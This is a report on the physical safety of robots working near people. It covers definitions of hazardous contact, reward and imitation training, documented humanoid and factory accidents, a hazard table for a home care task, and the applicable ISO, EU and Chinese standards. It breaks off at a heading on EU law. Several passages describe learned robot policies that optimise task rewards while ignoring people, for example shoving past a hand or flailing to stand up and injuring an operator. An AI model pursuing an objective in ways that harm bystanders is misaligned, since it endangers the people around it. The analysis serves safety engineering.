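# Physical safety of robots near people: defining hazardous contact and building it into rewards, training data and safeguards

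## Robots that touch people, and how rewards train them

A robot can injure a person by striking them, clamping their hand against a bench, falling on them, or pressing something hot or sharp against their skin. Hazardous contact is contact between a robot and a person that can cause harm because of its force, pressure, duration or location on the body, or because of the object the robot is holding. Factories long avoided such contact by keeping people away from moving robot arms, but a robot can't keep its distance if its job is to work beside an assembler, hand someone a cup or help a patient out of a chair. Many newer robots also learn their movements through training, and a reward for finishing the task alone does not discourage movements that hurt people nearby.

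### Which robots, and which contact

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. The definition comes from ISO/DIS 8373, a draft of the new edition of ISO's robotics vocabulary, which also classifies robots by intended use as industrial, service or medical.

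The oldest case is the factory arm behind a fence. The fence keeps people out while the arm moves, so the arm can be fast and strong. People still go inside to program, maintain and repair it. ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot applications, covers those phases as well as normal production (ISO, 2025).

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot used in an application where people may share its space without a fence. A worker may then reach into its path by accident, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* points out. The name is slightly misleading and isn't used in ISO 10218-2, because designers can verify only a whole application as collaborative, never an arm on its own. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots illustrated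 this at a safety conference in 2016 by asking whether a "wimpy" robot that handles a knife is an acceptable collaborative application. ISO gives the example of a small hot metal bolt, which is a more hazardous load than a large box of paper tissues.

ISO's draft vocabulary also defines humanoid robots, as robots with a body, a head and limbs that look and move like a human. The definition doesn't specify what the robot is used for, so a humanoid may work in a warehouse or a kitchen. Two-legged humanoids are balancing robots, which fall if their active control stops. Cutting their power therefore creates a falling hazard, although it usually makes an arm bolted to a bench less dangerous.

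Most care and home robots count as service robots. ISO's list of personal tasks for service robots includes physical support, grooming and cooking. ISO 10218-2 does not apply to these robots. It assumes a workplace where public access is barred or restricted and everyone allowed in is a working adult. A household can include toddlers, frail people and guests, none of whom have been trained to keep clear of a moving arm.

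In all these settings, some contact is part of the task and some is accidental. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) study a robot that picks small objects such as screws out of a person's hand, where touching the hand is hard to avoid. They observe that most work on safe robot motion treats any contact as a failure. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) survey jobs that need sustained contact, such as massaging a person. In such jobs, motion and force depend on each other. If a controller commands a position even slightly inside a stiff surface, the robot can push very hard on that surface. The same problem arises when a robot helps someone stand up and the surface is a ribcage or a forearm.

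Where an application allows contact, an incidental touch must cause neither pain nor injury, according to *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, a guide to the 2016 specification for collaborative robots. Designers should still keep contact situations to a minimum, according to *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) from DGUV, the German accident insurers. Forbidding all touch would meet both requirements, but the robot could not then give a massage or take a screw from a person's hand.

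### Hazard, harm and risk

In machine safety, harm is physical injury or damage to health, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) takes these definitions from ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk assessment. The EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex) has nearly the same wording for hazard and risk. A pan of hot oil on a stove is a hazard, and the burn it can cause is the harm. The risk is low while the kitchen is empty and rises when a child walks in, although the hazard is the same. People often confuse hazard and risk in conversation, and French can use *risque* for both, as Electropedia's entry *risk* (2013) notes.

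Engineers often name a hazard after the harm they expect from it. The IEC, the standards body for electrical technology, includes "crushing hazard" and "cutting hazard" among its examples. A gripper that can close on a finger is a crushing hazard, and if it holds a knife, it is also a cutting hazard. The definition of risk doesn't specify how to combine probability with severity, for instance by multiplying them, so someone has to judge whether a bruise every week is worse than a fractured skull once in ten years. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer makes that judgement fairly late in a fixed sequence: it determines the limits of the machine, including readily foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, estimates the risks, decides whether they need reducing, and then eliminates or reduces them.

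Standards set separate limits for two kinds of contact between robots and people. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part so that it cannot move away. In transient contact, the impact is short and the body part can recoil. IBF Solutions gives a clamped hand and a pushed upper arm, respectively, as typical cases. The limits differ partly because a clamped hand bears the load for as long as the robot keeps pressing, while the load on a pushed upper arm ends when the arm moves away.

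Quasi-static and transient contact can be hard to tell apart. In the 2016 wording of ISO/TS 15066, which Certifico reproduces, contact is quasi-static if the body part "can be clamped" and transient if it "is not clamped" and can recoil. A hand resting on a bench under a descending gripper could fit either definition. At first touch the hand is not clamped, but the bench makes clamping possible, and the hand may or may not slip out in time. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) calls the specification's definitions logically conflicting and warns that assessors may classify the same collision differently, which could leave the person less protected. A cautious assessor treats the hand on the bench as a case of clamping.

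### How a robot learns to act

A policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next action. A programmer fixes the movements of a conventional factory arm, whereas a learned policy uses a neural network to compute them. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until the robot moves as intended.

Such a network can be small. The one used by Mulkana and colleagues has two hidden layers of 256 units. It takes nine numbers as input, which give the gripper's position, the hand's position and the gripper's velocity along three axes. It outputs three numbers, the distance to move next along each axis.

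Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The robot, usually a simulated one at first, tries an action, and the training program computes a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many attempts the learning algorithm makes actions more likely if high rewards tend to follow them. The quantity it tries to maximise is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is usually a little below 1, so that a late reward counts for less than an early one. Mulkana and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and cut each attempt off after 150 steps.

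Imitation learning needs no reward. A person steers the robot through the task many times, often by remote control, while a computer records what the cameras saw and what the robot did. Training then raises the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action in each recorded situation. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write the quantity to minimise, averaged over the demonstrations, as

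−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, l)

where π is the policy, aₜ the demonstrated action, o₁…oₜ everything observed up to that moment and l the instruction in words.

Preference learning uses human judgements instead of demonstrations. A person compares two robot behaviours and picks the better one. A program can use many such choices to fit a reward that scores the chosen behaviour above the rejected one, and reinforcement learning can then maximise that reward. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the policy from the pairs without fitting a separate reward. Li and colleagues point out that both methods are harder to use on a physical robot, because real trials cost a lot to collect and a bad trial can break things or hurt someone.

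Many general-purpose robots now run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the red block" and outputs robot movements. In Li and colleagues' description, a visual encoder turns the images into lists of numbers, a large language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into motor commands. The encoder and language model first learn from text and images on the internet, before any robot is involved. The model then learns to imitate robot demonstrations from collections such as Open X-Embodiment, which holds about a million of them from 22 types of robot. Preference training sometimes follows, and *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists reinforcement learning as a further stage. Many of these models output a batch of movements at once, and the robot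 carries out the whole batch before the model receives new camera images, so the model can't respond to a person who steps in during that time.

### What the objective leaves out

Training optimizes only what its objective measures. Suppose the reward counts only the distance to a target and a bonus for arriving, with no term for people. A hand or a table edge in the way then matters only if it holds the gripper up, not if the gripper can shove past. Someone can get hurt even if the program has no bugs and the learning algorithm has no flaws. A person's hand counts for more than a table edge only if the objective gives it a different value.

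Mulkana and colleagues use a bonus of 500 for reaching the object and a discount factor of 0.99. At the start, the bonus is worth about 303 if it arrives after 50 steps and about 274 if it arrives after 60. A ten-step detour around somebody's forearm therefore reduces the bonus's discounted value by about 29 points, and nothing in the reward offsets that loss. The distance term would usually widen the gap, since the robot spends longer away from its target. When the researchers trained a policy in simulation on the reaching term alone, it exceeded 50 newtons on the hand in 52% of runs.

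*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. The paper explains that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects". The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything in advance. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) likewise says that rewarding the task may be easy, but penalising the many possible side effects is hard.

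As one remedy, Amodei and colleagues considered penalising change in general, measured against what would have happened had the robot done nothing. They noted that suddenly doing nothing may be dangerous if the robot is carrying a heavy box. The same is true of a balancing robot in mid-stride. Contact with people is an easier problem in one respect, because a designer can specify it beforehand and often measure it, for example as a force on a hand. But measuring force can miss hazards, because a sensor in the robot's wrist registers much the same push whether the gripper holds a box of tissues or a hot bolt.

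The argument holds only partly for robots that learn by imitation. If the people who gave the demonstrations steered around bystanders, the policy may learn to do the same in similar situations. But the imitation formula gives every recorded step the same weight, so a given error in the predicted action is penalized as much beside a coffee cup as beside an eye. Zhang and colleagues add that recordings of failures and near misses in contact are scarce, which leaves a policy with few examples of what to avoid. They doubt that a vision-language-action model can get the missing caution from its training text about knives and fingers, because in their survey such models still make mistakes when turning this knowledge into where and how hard to press. Preference data can fill the gap only to the extent that the person comparing two recordings notices the dangerous touch and rates that recording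 lower.

### A screw on an open palm

One robot lifts a screw from a worker's open palm. According to Mulkana and colleagues, palm up is the most secure posture for this kind of handover, but it requires the gripper to close right above the skin.

The builder first lists what can go wrong. The gripper may press into the palm, pinch skin along with the screw, or swing past the worker's face on the way back. The builder must describe each hazard precisely enough for a sensor or an observer to recognise it. The builder then identifies the standards and laws for that workplace, which would differ if the palm belonged to a child at home. The builder also needs numbers for the highest force the palm may take, a speed that keeps an impact below that force, and the distance at which the arm must slow down.

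The builder then designs the reward and decides how much speed to give up for a gentler touch. The builder may instead decide not to trade force against speed at all, and set a separate limit on force during training. If the policy learns from recordings or comparisons, someone has to label the dangerous touches in them. A force limit chosen for blunt screws will not cover a palm that holds a scalpel, or an instruction to press the screw into the hand. The learned policy can get any of this wrong, so the arm also needs protection that works whatever the policy commands. Testing comes last and should start on an instrumented dummy hand.

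## Listing the hazards and defining unsafe behaviour

To list the hazards, the builder divides the task into phases and writes down, for each phase, who may be near the robot, which robot part or held object can reach which part of their body, and what happens if something fails.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) describes a hazard list that a Korean electronics manufacturer made for a robot that assembles smartphone camera modules. The worker comes within two metres of the robot, with no barrier between them, and interacts with it twice in each cycle, to load parts and unload finished modules. The company found 27 hazards (21 mechanical, four electrical and two ergonomic) and judged that 20 needed immediate measures.

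Lee and colleagues fault this list, and two for other robot tasks, for leaving out the operator's habits and state of mind. In 237 of the 369 Korean robot accidents they studied, the direct cause was what they call unsafe behaviour by people, such as entering a dangerous area. Designers can still address some of this behaviour because they can foresee it. In a typical accident in the data, a worker reaches in to remove a stray object without properly stopping the robot, so clearing a jam belongs on the list as a phase of the task.

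The list also has to cover parts of the robot that do no work. In 1984 the back end of a robot at a US die-casting plant crushed a worker against a fixed pole. Neither he nor his colleagues seemed to have recognised the pole as a hazard, according to the CDC (1985), the US public health agency. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, adds that the worker had crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal and had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

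The hazard list needs separate entries for faults and restarts. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed them. Another had climbed onto a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine began its next cycle. Stopping can also cause harm. A gripper that loses power may stay closed on a finger or open and drop a pan, depending on its design.

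### Kinds of harm, with documented cases

Impact is the hazard in most recent videos of humanoids. In June 2026, news outlets reported that a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, had kicked a young boy in the stomach at a show in Xinjiang. He doubled over and collapsed but was not seriously injured, according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026). *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that the boy had leaned in close during a spinning kick and that such shows feature preprogrammed moves. Neither account mentions remote control. If the kick was part of the program, the robot may have performed it correctly, and the hazard was that a child could get within range of its foot.

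A similar robot hit a boy in the face at a dance show in Shaanxi on 21 March 2026. According to NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026), it was inside a cordon and continued its programmed routine as handlers moved in to pull it away. The cordon was evidently within reach of its arms. Infobae reported in November 2026 that the arm also grazed a second child. Lim writes that the robot injured a child but doesn't describe the injury.

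A robot can still strike people while under remote control. On 7 September 2026, a humanoid in Shaoxing kicked the controller out of the hand of the engineer operating it. He was unhurt. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China* reports that nobody had announced a cause, whereas *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, reports that the developers blamed control feedback or a miscalibrated motion sensor. The engineer could not control the robot until he picked the controller up again, so a hazard list for a robot like this should include losing the controller.

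Video alone rarely shows how autonomous a robot was. In a shop in Saratov, Russia, a humanoid robot made kicking movements towards a customer who had pushed it. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) notes that the robot's programming, its contact sensors or a remote operator could each explain the movements.

A robot can clamp and injure someone without being autonomous or malfunctioning, as happened to an engineer at Tesla's Texas factory in 2021. Infobae dates the accident to 2023, the year the press reported it. Fortune (2023), relaying witness accounts from The Information, reports that he was working on three robots and didn't realise that only two were off. The third pinned him against a surface and drove its claws into his back and arm. A colleague pressed the emergency stop, and the engineer got free and fell down a scrap-metal chute. According to Audacy's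 *Tesla engineer says he was attacked by a robot*, the robot was making its normal motions and the engineer needed no time off work.

Even a light touch from a sharp or hot object can injure someone. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims. Open wounds were the most common diagnosis, with 328 cases, while burns accounted for 36. The diagnoses alone don't show whether the robot's arm, its tool or a workpiece caused the injury.

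A falling robot can hurt people with its weight and with its attempts to get up. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes a G1 robot that lost its balance in front of a crowd in China. A man who appeared to be its operator tried to catch it, and its thrashing limbs left him with a bleeding nose. Eren Chen, who says he works for a competing robot maker, Booster Robotics, blamed training that rewards the robot for doing whatever it takes to stand up. If he is right, the training objective failed to account for people nearby, but he was judging the robot from outside. Whatever the cause, the hazard list should include injury to someone who tries to catch a falling robot.

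Loads and loose parts can fall or fly off. Unitree's H2-X lost part of a leg during a failed side flip in Hangzhou in October 2026, according to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026). In 12 accidents in the Korean data, robot parts or tools came loose and struck someone.

Entanglement starts when a moving joint catches hair, a sleeve or a cord, and then pulls the person in. When a robot knocks someone over, the floor or a nearby machine may cause most of the injury. Layne would count a death as robot-related if a robot's arm knocked a worker into a second machine that killed them. In Ohio, falls, slips and trips made up 10.6% of the claims and 29.5% of the costs, although that category is not limited to falls that a robot caused.

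A robot can also cause harm by failing to act. If someone is halfway out of a chair with their weight on the robot's forearms, they will fall if the arms go slack. A force sensor in the arm would register only a drop in load, which a program that checks for excessive force would count as an improvement.

### Injury counts and the record of humanoids

Layne counted 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States from 1992 to 2017. NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute where Layne works, had earlier reported 61 for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015. There is no agreed definition of a robot, and Layne kept only cases whose incident descriptions confirmed that a robot was involved. The higher figure may come from a looser search, and Layne's count is better documented.

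Running machinery caught or compressed the worker in 25 of the 41 deaths. The same kind of event accounts for only 13% of the Ohio claims, 85% of which involved only medical care or at most a week off work. The two sets of records cover different places and years, but they suggest that clamping is much more common among deaths than among minor injuries. In Korea, 52% of the accidents involved jamming or crushing and 36% involved collisions. The most common injuries were to the hands and fingers (31%), followed by the head and face (24%).

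Twenty-four of the US deaths involved maintenance, and in at least 12 of them the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. A hazard list that covers only normal production would leave out more than half of the deaths.

These figures come mostly from factories, and none accounts for how many hours people spent near robots. A builder can use them to decide which hazards to look for, but not to estimate how likely a home robot is to hurt someone.

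Much less evidence exists about humanoids. In mid-2026 manufacturers said they knew of no one killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The companies have an interest in saying so, and few people have yet worked beside these machines. Robots from Agility, one of the manufacturers, were working inside a Plexiglas cage, for example. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and a safety engineer interviewed for the report warned that one could crush someone if it fell.

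In a 2025 lawsuit against the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, a whistleblower alleged that the company's robots were strong enough to crush a human skull. According to Futurism, the whistleblower also alleged that one robot malfunctioned, narrowly missed an employee and punched a deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. If this happened, an injury count would omit it because the robot hit nobody.

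### What should count as unsafe

A training program or a test needs a rule for deciding which events are unsafe. The rule could count any contact, uncomfortable contact, painful contact, injury, or unacceptable risk as unsafe. These definitions lead to different results for ordinary jobs such as handing over a cup, hugging someone, helping someone stand up, and carrying a knife.

A rule that counts **any contact** as unsafe is the easiest to check, but it forbids hugs, help in standing up, and any handover in which fingers touch the gripper. It allows a robot to carry a bare knife past someone's neck as long as the blade doesn't touch them. It rates dropping a person as safer than holding on, because dropping them ends the contact. The rule also misses harm from fright. NDTV reports that a Unitree robot in Macau scared an elderly woman so badly in March 2026 that she needed hospital treatment,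 and mentions no contact.

Unsafe behaviour can be defined as **contact beyond comfort**, meaning contact that the person finds uncomfortable. This definition suits a hug, since a hug that feels wrong has failed whatever the force. It also works for a handover if the person can say that the robot pushed the cup into their hand too hard. It works badly when a robot helps someone stand up, because a grip firm enough to hold a heavy man may well be uncomfortable, and a robot that loosens its grip when he winces may drop him. People can also feel comfortable when they are in danger. A person with nerve damage may feel fine while a hot mug burns their hand, and someone may not notice the flat of a knife resting on their sleeve. Force sensors don't measure comfort, so someone has to ask the person about it.

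Contact can be defined as unsafe when it exceeds the load at which slight pain begins. Researchers can measure this threshold on volunteers, and a sensor can check contacts against it. Limits for collaborative robots use this threshold, and it works well for handing over blunt objects. But a healthy adult's threshold may be too high for a hug with someone whose ribs are fragile. A limit based on pain may also be too strict for a woman with an arthritic shoulder, because any useful help in standing up hurts her a little. The threshold is the wrong measure for a knife, since a thin edge can cut at a force that would be painless from a blunt surface.

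Unsafe behaviour could be defined as behaviour that causes **injury**. This definition allows the robot to help the woman with the sore shoulder and counts a knife cut as unsafe. But it would also allow a gripper to pinch someone painfully at every handover, or a hug that hurts without leaving a mark. People may also disagree about whether a bruise is an injury, and bruises were the second most common diagnosis in the Ohio claims, with 304 cases. The larger problem is that behaviour counts as unsafe only after someone is injured. The kick in Shaoxing would be classed as safe because it injured nobody.

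Defining unsafe behaviour as **unacceptable risk** covers the Shaoxing kick, the knife near the neck and the chance of dropping someone, because it includes harm that could have happened. It also allows a fair comparison when a robot helps someone stand up, since the person may otherwise try alone and fall. But sensors can't measure risk directly, so the builder has to estimate the probability of events that this robot may never have caused, and someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A small chance of a pinch during a handover may be tolerable for a trained assembler but not for a toddler. Low risk also doesn't justify a hug that the person hasn't agreed to.

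The builder can combine these definitions. Risk should determine which hazards go on the list and how much protection each one needs, and each hazard needs its own observable sign. For blunt contact, the sign can be a force above the limit for that part of the body, with the limits set separately. For a knife, it can be where the blade is and which way it points. Under the combined definition, a robot behaves unsafely if it causes hazardous contact, makes such contact likely, or withdraws support that someone depends on. This definition doesn't cover fright, which needs a separate entry on the list.

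### A hazard table for one home task

Suppose a two-legged robot brings a mug of hot tea to an 82-year-old woman in an armchair, sets it down beside her and then helps her stand. Her three-year-old grandson is playing in the room.

In the table below, severity is minor for brief pain or a bruise, serious for an injury that needs treatment, and grave for one that could kill or permanently disable. Exposure is how often someone is in a position to be hurt during that phase. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens while they are in that position. The ratings are illustrative judgements for a robot with no special protection.

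| Phase | Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Exposure | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking in | A knee or swinging arm hits the boy's face | Serious | Medium | Frequent | A limb moves towards his head and is too close to stop in time |
| Walking in | The mug slips and falls on the boy | Serious | Low | Frequent | The mug slides or tilts in the gripper |
| Setting the mug down | The mug traps the woman's fingers against the table | Minor | Low | Occasional | Downward force rises before the mug reaches table height |
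| After setting it down | The boy pulls the hot tea over himself | Serious | Medium | Frequent | The robot lets go of a hot mug within his reach |
| Reaching for the woman | A joint catches her hair or cardigan | Serious | Low | Every time | The arm meets a pull that its own motion doesn't explain |
| Lifting | The arms squeeze her ribs | Serious | Medium | Every time | Force exceeds the contact limit for the chest |
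| Lifting | The robot pulls her off balance | Grave | Medium | Every time | Her hips move sideways beyond her feet |
| Lifting | The robot lets go too early | Grave | Low | Every time | Load leaves its arms before her feet take her weight |
| All phases on foot | The robot falls on one of them | Grave | Low | Frequent | It tilts too far to recover with a person within falling distance |

Multiplying the ratings into a single score could rank the robot's fall and the early release below the spilled tea, because both are unlikely. The builder should therefore look at every grave hazard separately. A power cut could make the robot stop supporting the woman and topple towards her at the same time, so this robot needs separate protection against falls.

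The tea within the boy's reach is also easy to miss. The robot has delivered it without touching anyone, so a force sensor would register nothing. Someone reviewing a recording could recognise the danger only if the camera captured both the mug and the boy.

Some of the signs appear early enough to prevent harm. If a mug begins to slide, the robot has a moment to tighten its grip, whereas a force above the chest limit means the robot has already squeezed too hard. Other signs depend on equipment the robot may not have. To tell whether the woman's feet have taken her weight, it needs a pressure mat on the floor or a reliable estimate from its cameras. If it has neither, a person could still label an early release in a recording, but the robot could not detect the problem while holding her.

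## Finding the standards and laws that apply

After listing the hazards, the builder has to find out which standards and laws already cover them. The international safety standard that applies depends on who can enter the space, what the robot is for, and whether it falls over without power. A humanoid that moves from a warehouse to a living room therefore comes under different rules. The laws vary by country. In the EU, the builder must also check whether a learned component is meant to protect people, because an outside body may then have to assess it.

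| Robot and setting | Main safety standard | Status | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm in a workplace closed to the public | ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Published 2025 | Lifting people, loads such as molten metal |
| Arm on a mobile base in the same workplace | ISO 10218-1 and -2 for the arm only | Published 2025 | Hazards from the base driving around |
| Balancing robot in the same workplace | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in mid-2026, publication planned for 2028 | Homes and public places |
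| Service robot in a shop or home | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, revision in final approval in mid-2026 | Industrial and medical uses |
| Robot sold as a household appliance | IEC 63682 | Draft | Outdoor use |

### Voluntary standards and binding law

A standard is a technical document that companies choose to follow. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, the US trade association for automation, told a humanoid conference in early 2026 that standards are not law, but that companies have little choice once a customer or regulator demands certification (ZDNet Korea, *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, 2026). A law binds everyone it covers, but it often states only a general aim, such as protecting people from moving parts, without specifying the engineering needed to meet it.

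The EU connects laws and standards through harmonised standards. The law sets essential health and safety requirements, and a standard describes in detail how to meet them. When the European Commission lists that standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but must then show by other means that the machine is safe enough. The presumption doesn't extend to hazards outside the standard, so following ISO 10218 creates no presumption about the risk of a mobile base running over someone's foot.

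IBF Solutions reports that the Commission listed the European versions of both parts of ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026. A copyright dispute that followed a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice had put the listing in doubt. The listing is under the Machinery Directive, which a new regulation replaces in January 2027. Anyone who plans to sell a robot after that should check whether the Commission has also listed the standards under the new regulation.

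### Factory arms and ISO 10218

ISO 10218 has separate parts for the robot's maker and the integrator. Part 1, for the maker, treats the arm as partly completed machinery, which cannot perform a specific application by itself. Part 2 is for the integrator, who adds a gripper, a workpiece and a layout so that the arm can do a particular job. According to ISO (2025), the integrator's responsibilities run from design and commissioning through maintenance to disposal, and include reasonably foreseeable misuse. A laboratory that buys an arm, trains a policy for it and installs it beside workers has taken on the integrator's role.

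The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 replaced the 2011 edition after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The largest change for robots near people is that it incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for collaborative robots. The contact limits are now in Part 2 of ISO 10218, but older contracts and guides still cite ISO/TS 15066.

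The revision also introduced two classes of robot. IBF Solutions describes Class I as very weak robots that pose no significant hazard on any reasonable assessment, and Class II as all the others, which should be the vast majority. Class I robots are allowed to have less reliable control systems. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* says the standard includes a test of the maximum force a Class I arm can exert. The class describes only the bare arm, so it doesn't account for the knife in the earlier example of a "wimpy" robot.

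Other changes directly affect the hazard list. The 2011 edition required much the same reliability of every safety-related control function, but Part 2 now sets a default level for each one. It also includes guidance, previously separate, on grippers and on stations where people load and unload parts by hand. A "normal stop", used for example at the end of a shift, is now required and is meant to halt the machine without dropping its load. Part 1 now covers cybersecurity where an intrusion could make a robot unsafe.

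For most builders of learned robots, the exclusions matter more than the changes. Part 2 excludes healthcare and the lifting or transporting of people, as well as places open to the public. An industrial arm that helps a patient out of a chair is therefore outside the standard, even if its force never exceeds a contact limit. Part 2 covers an arm on a mobile platform but not the hazards of the platform's movement. Akshay Chalana, commenting under The Robot Report's article, concluded that the standard can apply to a humanoid's arms in a factory but never to its walking. ISO's list of exclusions supports that reading.

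### Service robots and the dispute over ISO 13482

A robot that serves people outside industry falls under ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. The revision, which ISO (2024) says began in November 2021, covers service robots in both personal and commercial use. By mid-2026, ISO had registered the final draft for formal approval.

The draft drew criticism before it was finished. *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, May 2026) says the revision addresses hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits, proposes no testing methods and has no means of enforcement. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argued in an interview for the article that nobody can establish a home robot's safety by measuring the machine alone. The robot changes what people do, he said,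 and their response changes what it perceives and does next. He also objected that older adults, often the intended users, have no systematic place in the groups that write the standard. Someone must decide whose gait counts as normal, which he considers a value judgement that engineers are making by default.

Part of this criticism goes too far, because test methods do exist. ISO/TR 23482-1, a companion report to the 2014 edition, describes safety tests for personal care robots. But each manufacturer decides from its own risk assessment which of those tests to run and with what settings, and may substitute others. Two makers of similar robots can therefore test them differently and both claim to have followed the standard. The complaint about enforcement applies to every voluntary standard, since only a law, a contract or a court can enforce one.

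Jae-Seong Lee's claim is narrower than the magazine's summary and harder to rebut. He says that binding criteria and tests are missing for hazards that arise between robot and person. He notes that the current guidance does acknowledge "incorrect autonomous decisions" as a hazard. Putting hot tea within a toddler's reach is such a decision, but a builder would find no pass mark for avoiding it.

For robots sold as household appliances, the IEC is preparing a separate standard, IEC 63682. The draft covers the reasonably foreseeable hazards that indoor robots, including battery-powered ones, pose to everyone in the home, according to DIN's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026).

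### Balancing robots between the standards

No existing standard fully covered two-legged robots in factories and warehouses, according to the proposal for a new one posted by BSI, the British standards body. ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of a robot moving around, ISO 13482 leaves out industrial use, and ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that must balance actively.

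ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which is ISO's term for balancing robots. This includes robots that balance on two wheels and four-legged robots that need active control to stay upright. Franklin said the committee chose this definition because the industry could not agree on what a humanoid is.

The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also doesn't cover robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control, which could leave out a humanoid that someone steers remotely to record demonstrations for imitation learning. The same robot would be covered once the learned policy controls its walking, although it can hurt a bystander in either mode.

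ISO approved the project in May 2025 on a 36-month schedule, with a target of about May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, according to ZDNet Korea. In mid-2026 the text was a committee draft that still needed a wider ISO vote and final approval. Part 1, the document due in 2028, covers the robot but not its integration into applications, which ISO plans to cover in Part 2. European standards bodies have opened a parallel project, listed in DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, which could eventually lead to a harmonised version.

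It is unclear how strict the standard will be. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component supplier in the working group, describes the aim as setting safety outcomes and letting manufacturers choose how to reach them. This approach suits a field whose control methods change every year, but it relies heavily on testing. A required outcome such as "does not fall on a bystander" protects people only to the extent that trials can show whether a robot meets it.

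### China's standards and robot identity codes

China is writing separate rules for humanoids. Early in 2026, a technical committee under its industry ministry presented a national system of standards for humanoids and other robots with learned control. Kommersant's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов* (2026) reports that more than 120 institutions contributed to the system's six parts, one of which covers safety and ethics. Another part, on computing, covers the life cycle of data and the training and deployment of models, according to 24 Chasa's *КМГ*.

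In August the ministry proposed drawing up at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including methods for grading what a robot can do and common rules for unique identifiers (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). In October regulators approved six national standards, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings (Gasgoo, *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots*, 2026). All six have the prefix GB/T, which marks a recommended standard in China.

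Binding rules may follow, as the ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards on 2 December 2026. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) lists mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design among their subjects. *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (72news.ru, 2026) reports that the consultation ran from 3 to 9 December and that each standard has 18 months for drafting. If drafting takes that long, the standards will be ready around mid-2028, at about the same time as ISO 25785-1.

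The ethics proposal would give every robot a unique code that nobody can alter. An investigator could use the code to identify a robot that hurt someone, which is rarely possible from video of a street incident. The code would be even more useful if it led to a record of the software version and policy running at the time, but the published outline doesn't mention one. Robots would also have to make clear that they are robots whenever they are switched on.

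Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots from fostering emotional* (2026) reports that one clause would require users to confirm intimate physical contact before it happens. This would make consent, and not only force, a condition of contact. The outline doesn't explain whether "intimate" includes a robot putting its arm around the ribs of someone who needs help to stand.

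### EU law after the 2026 Omnibus

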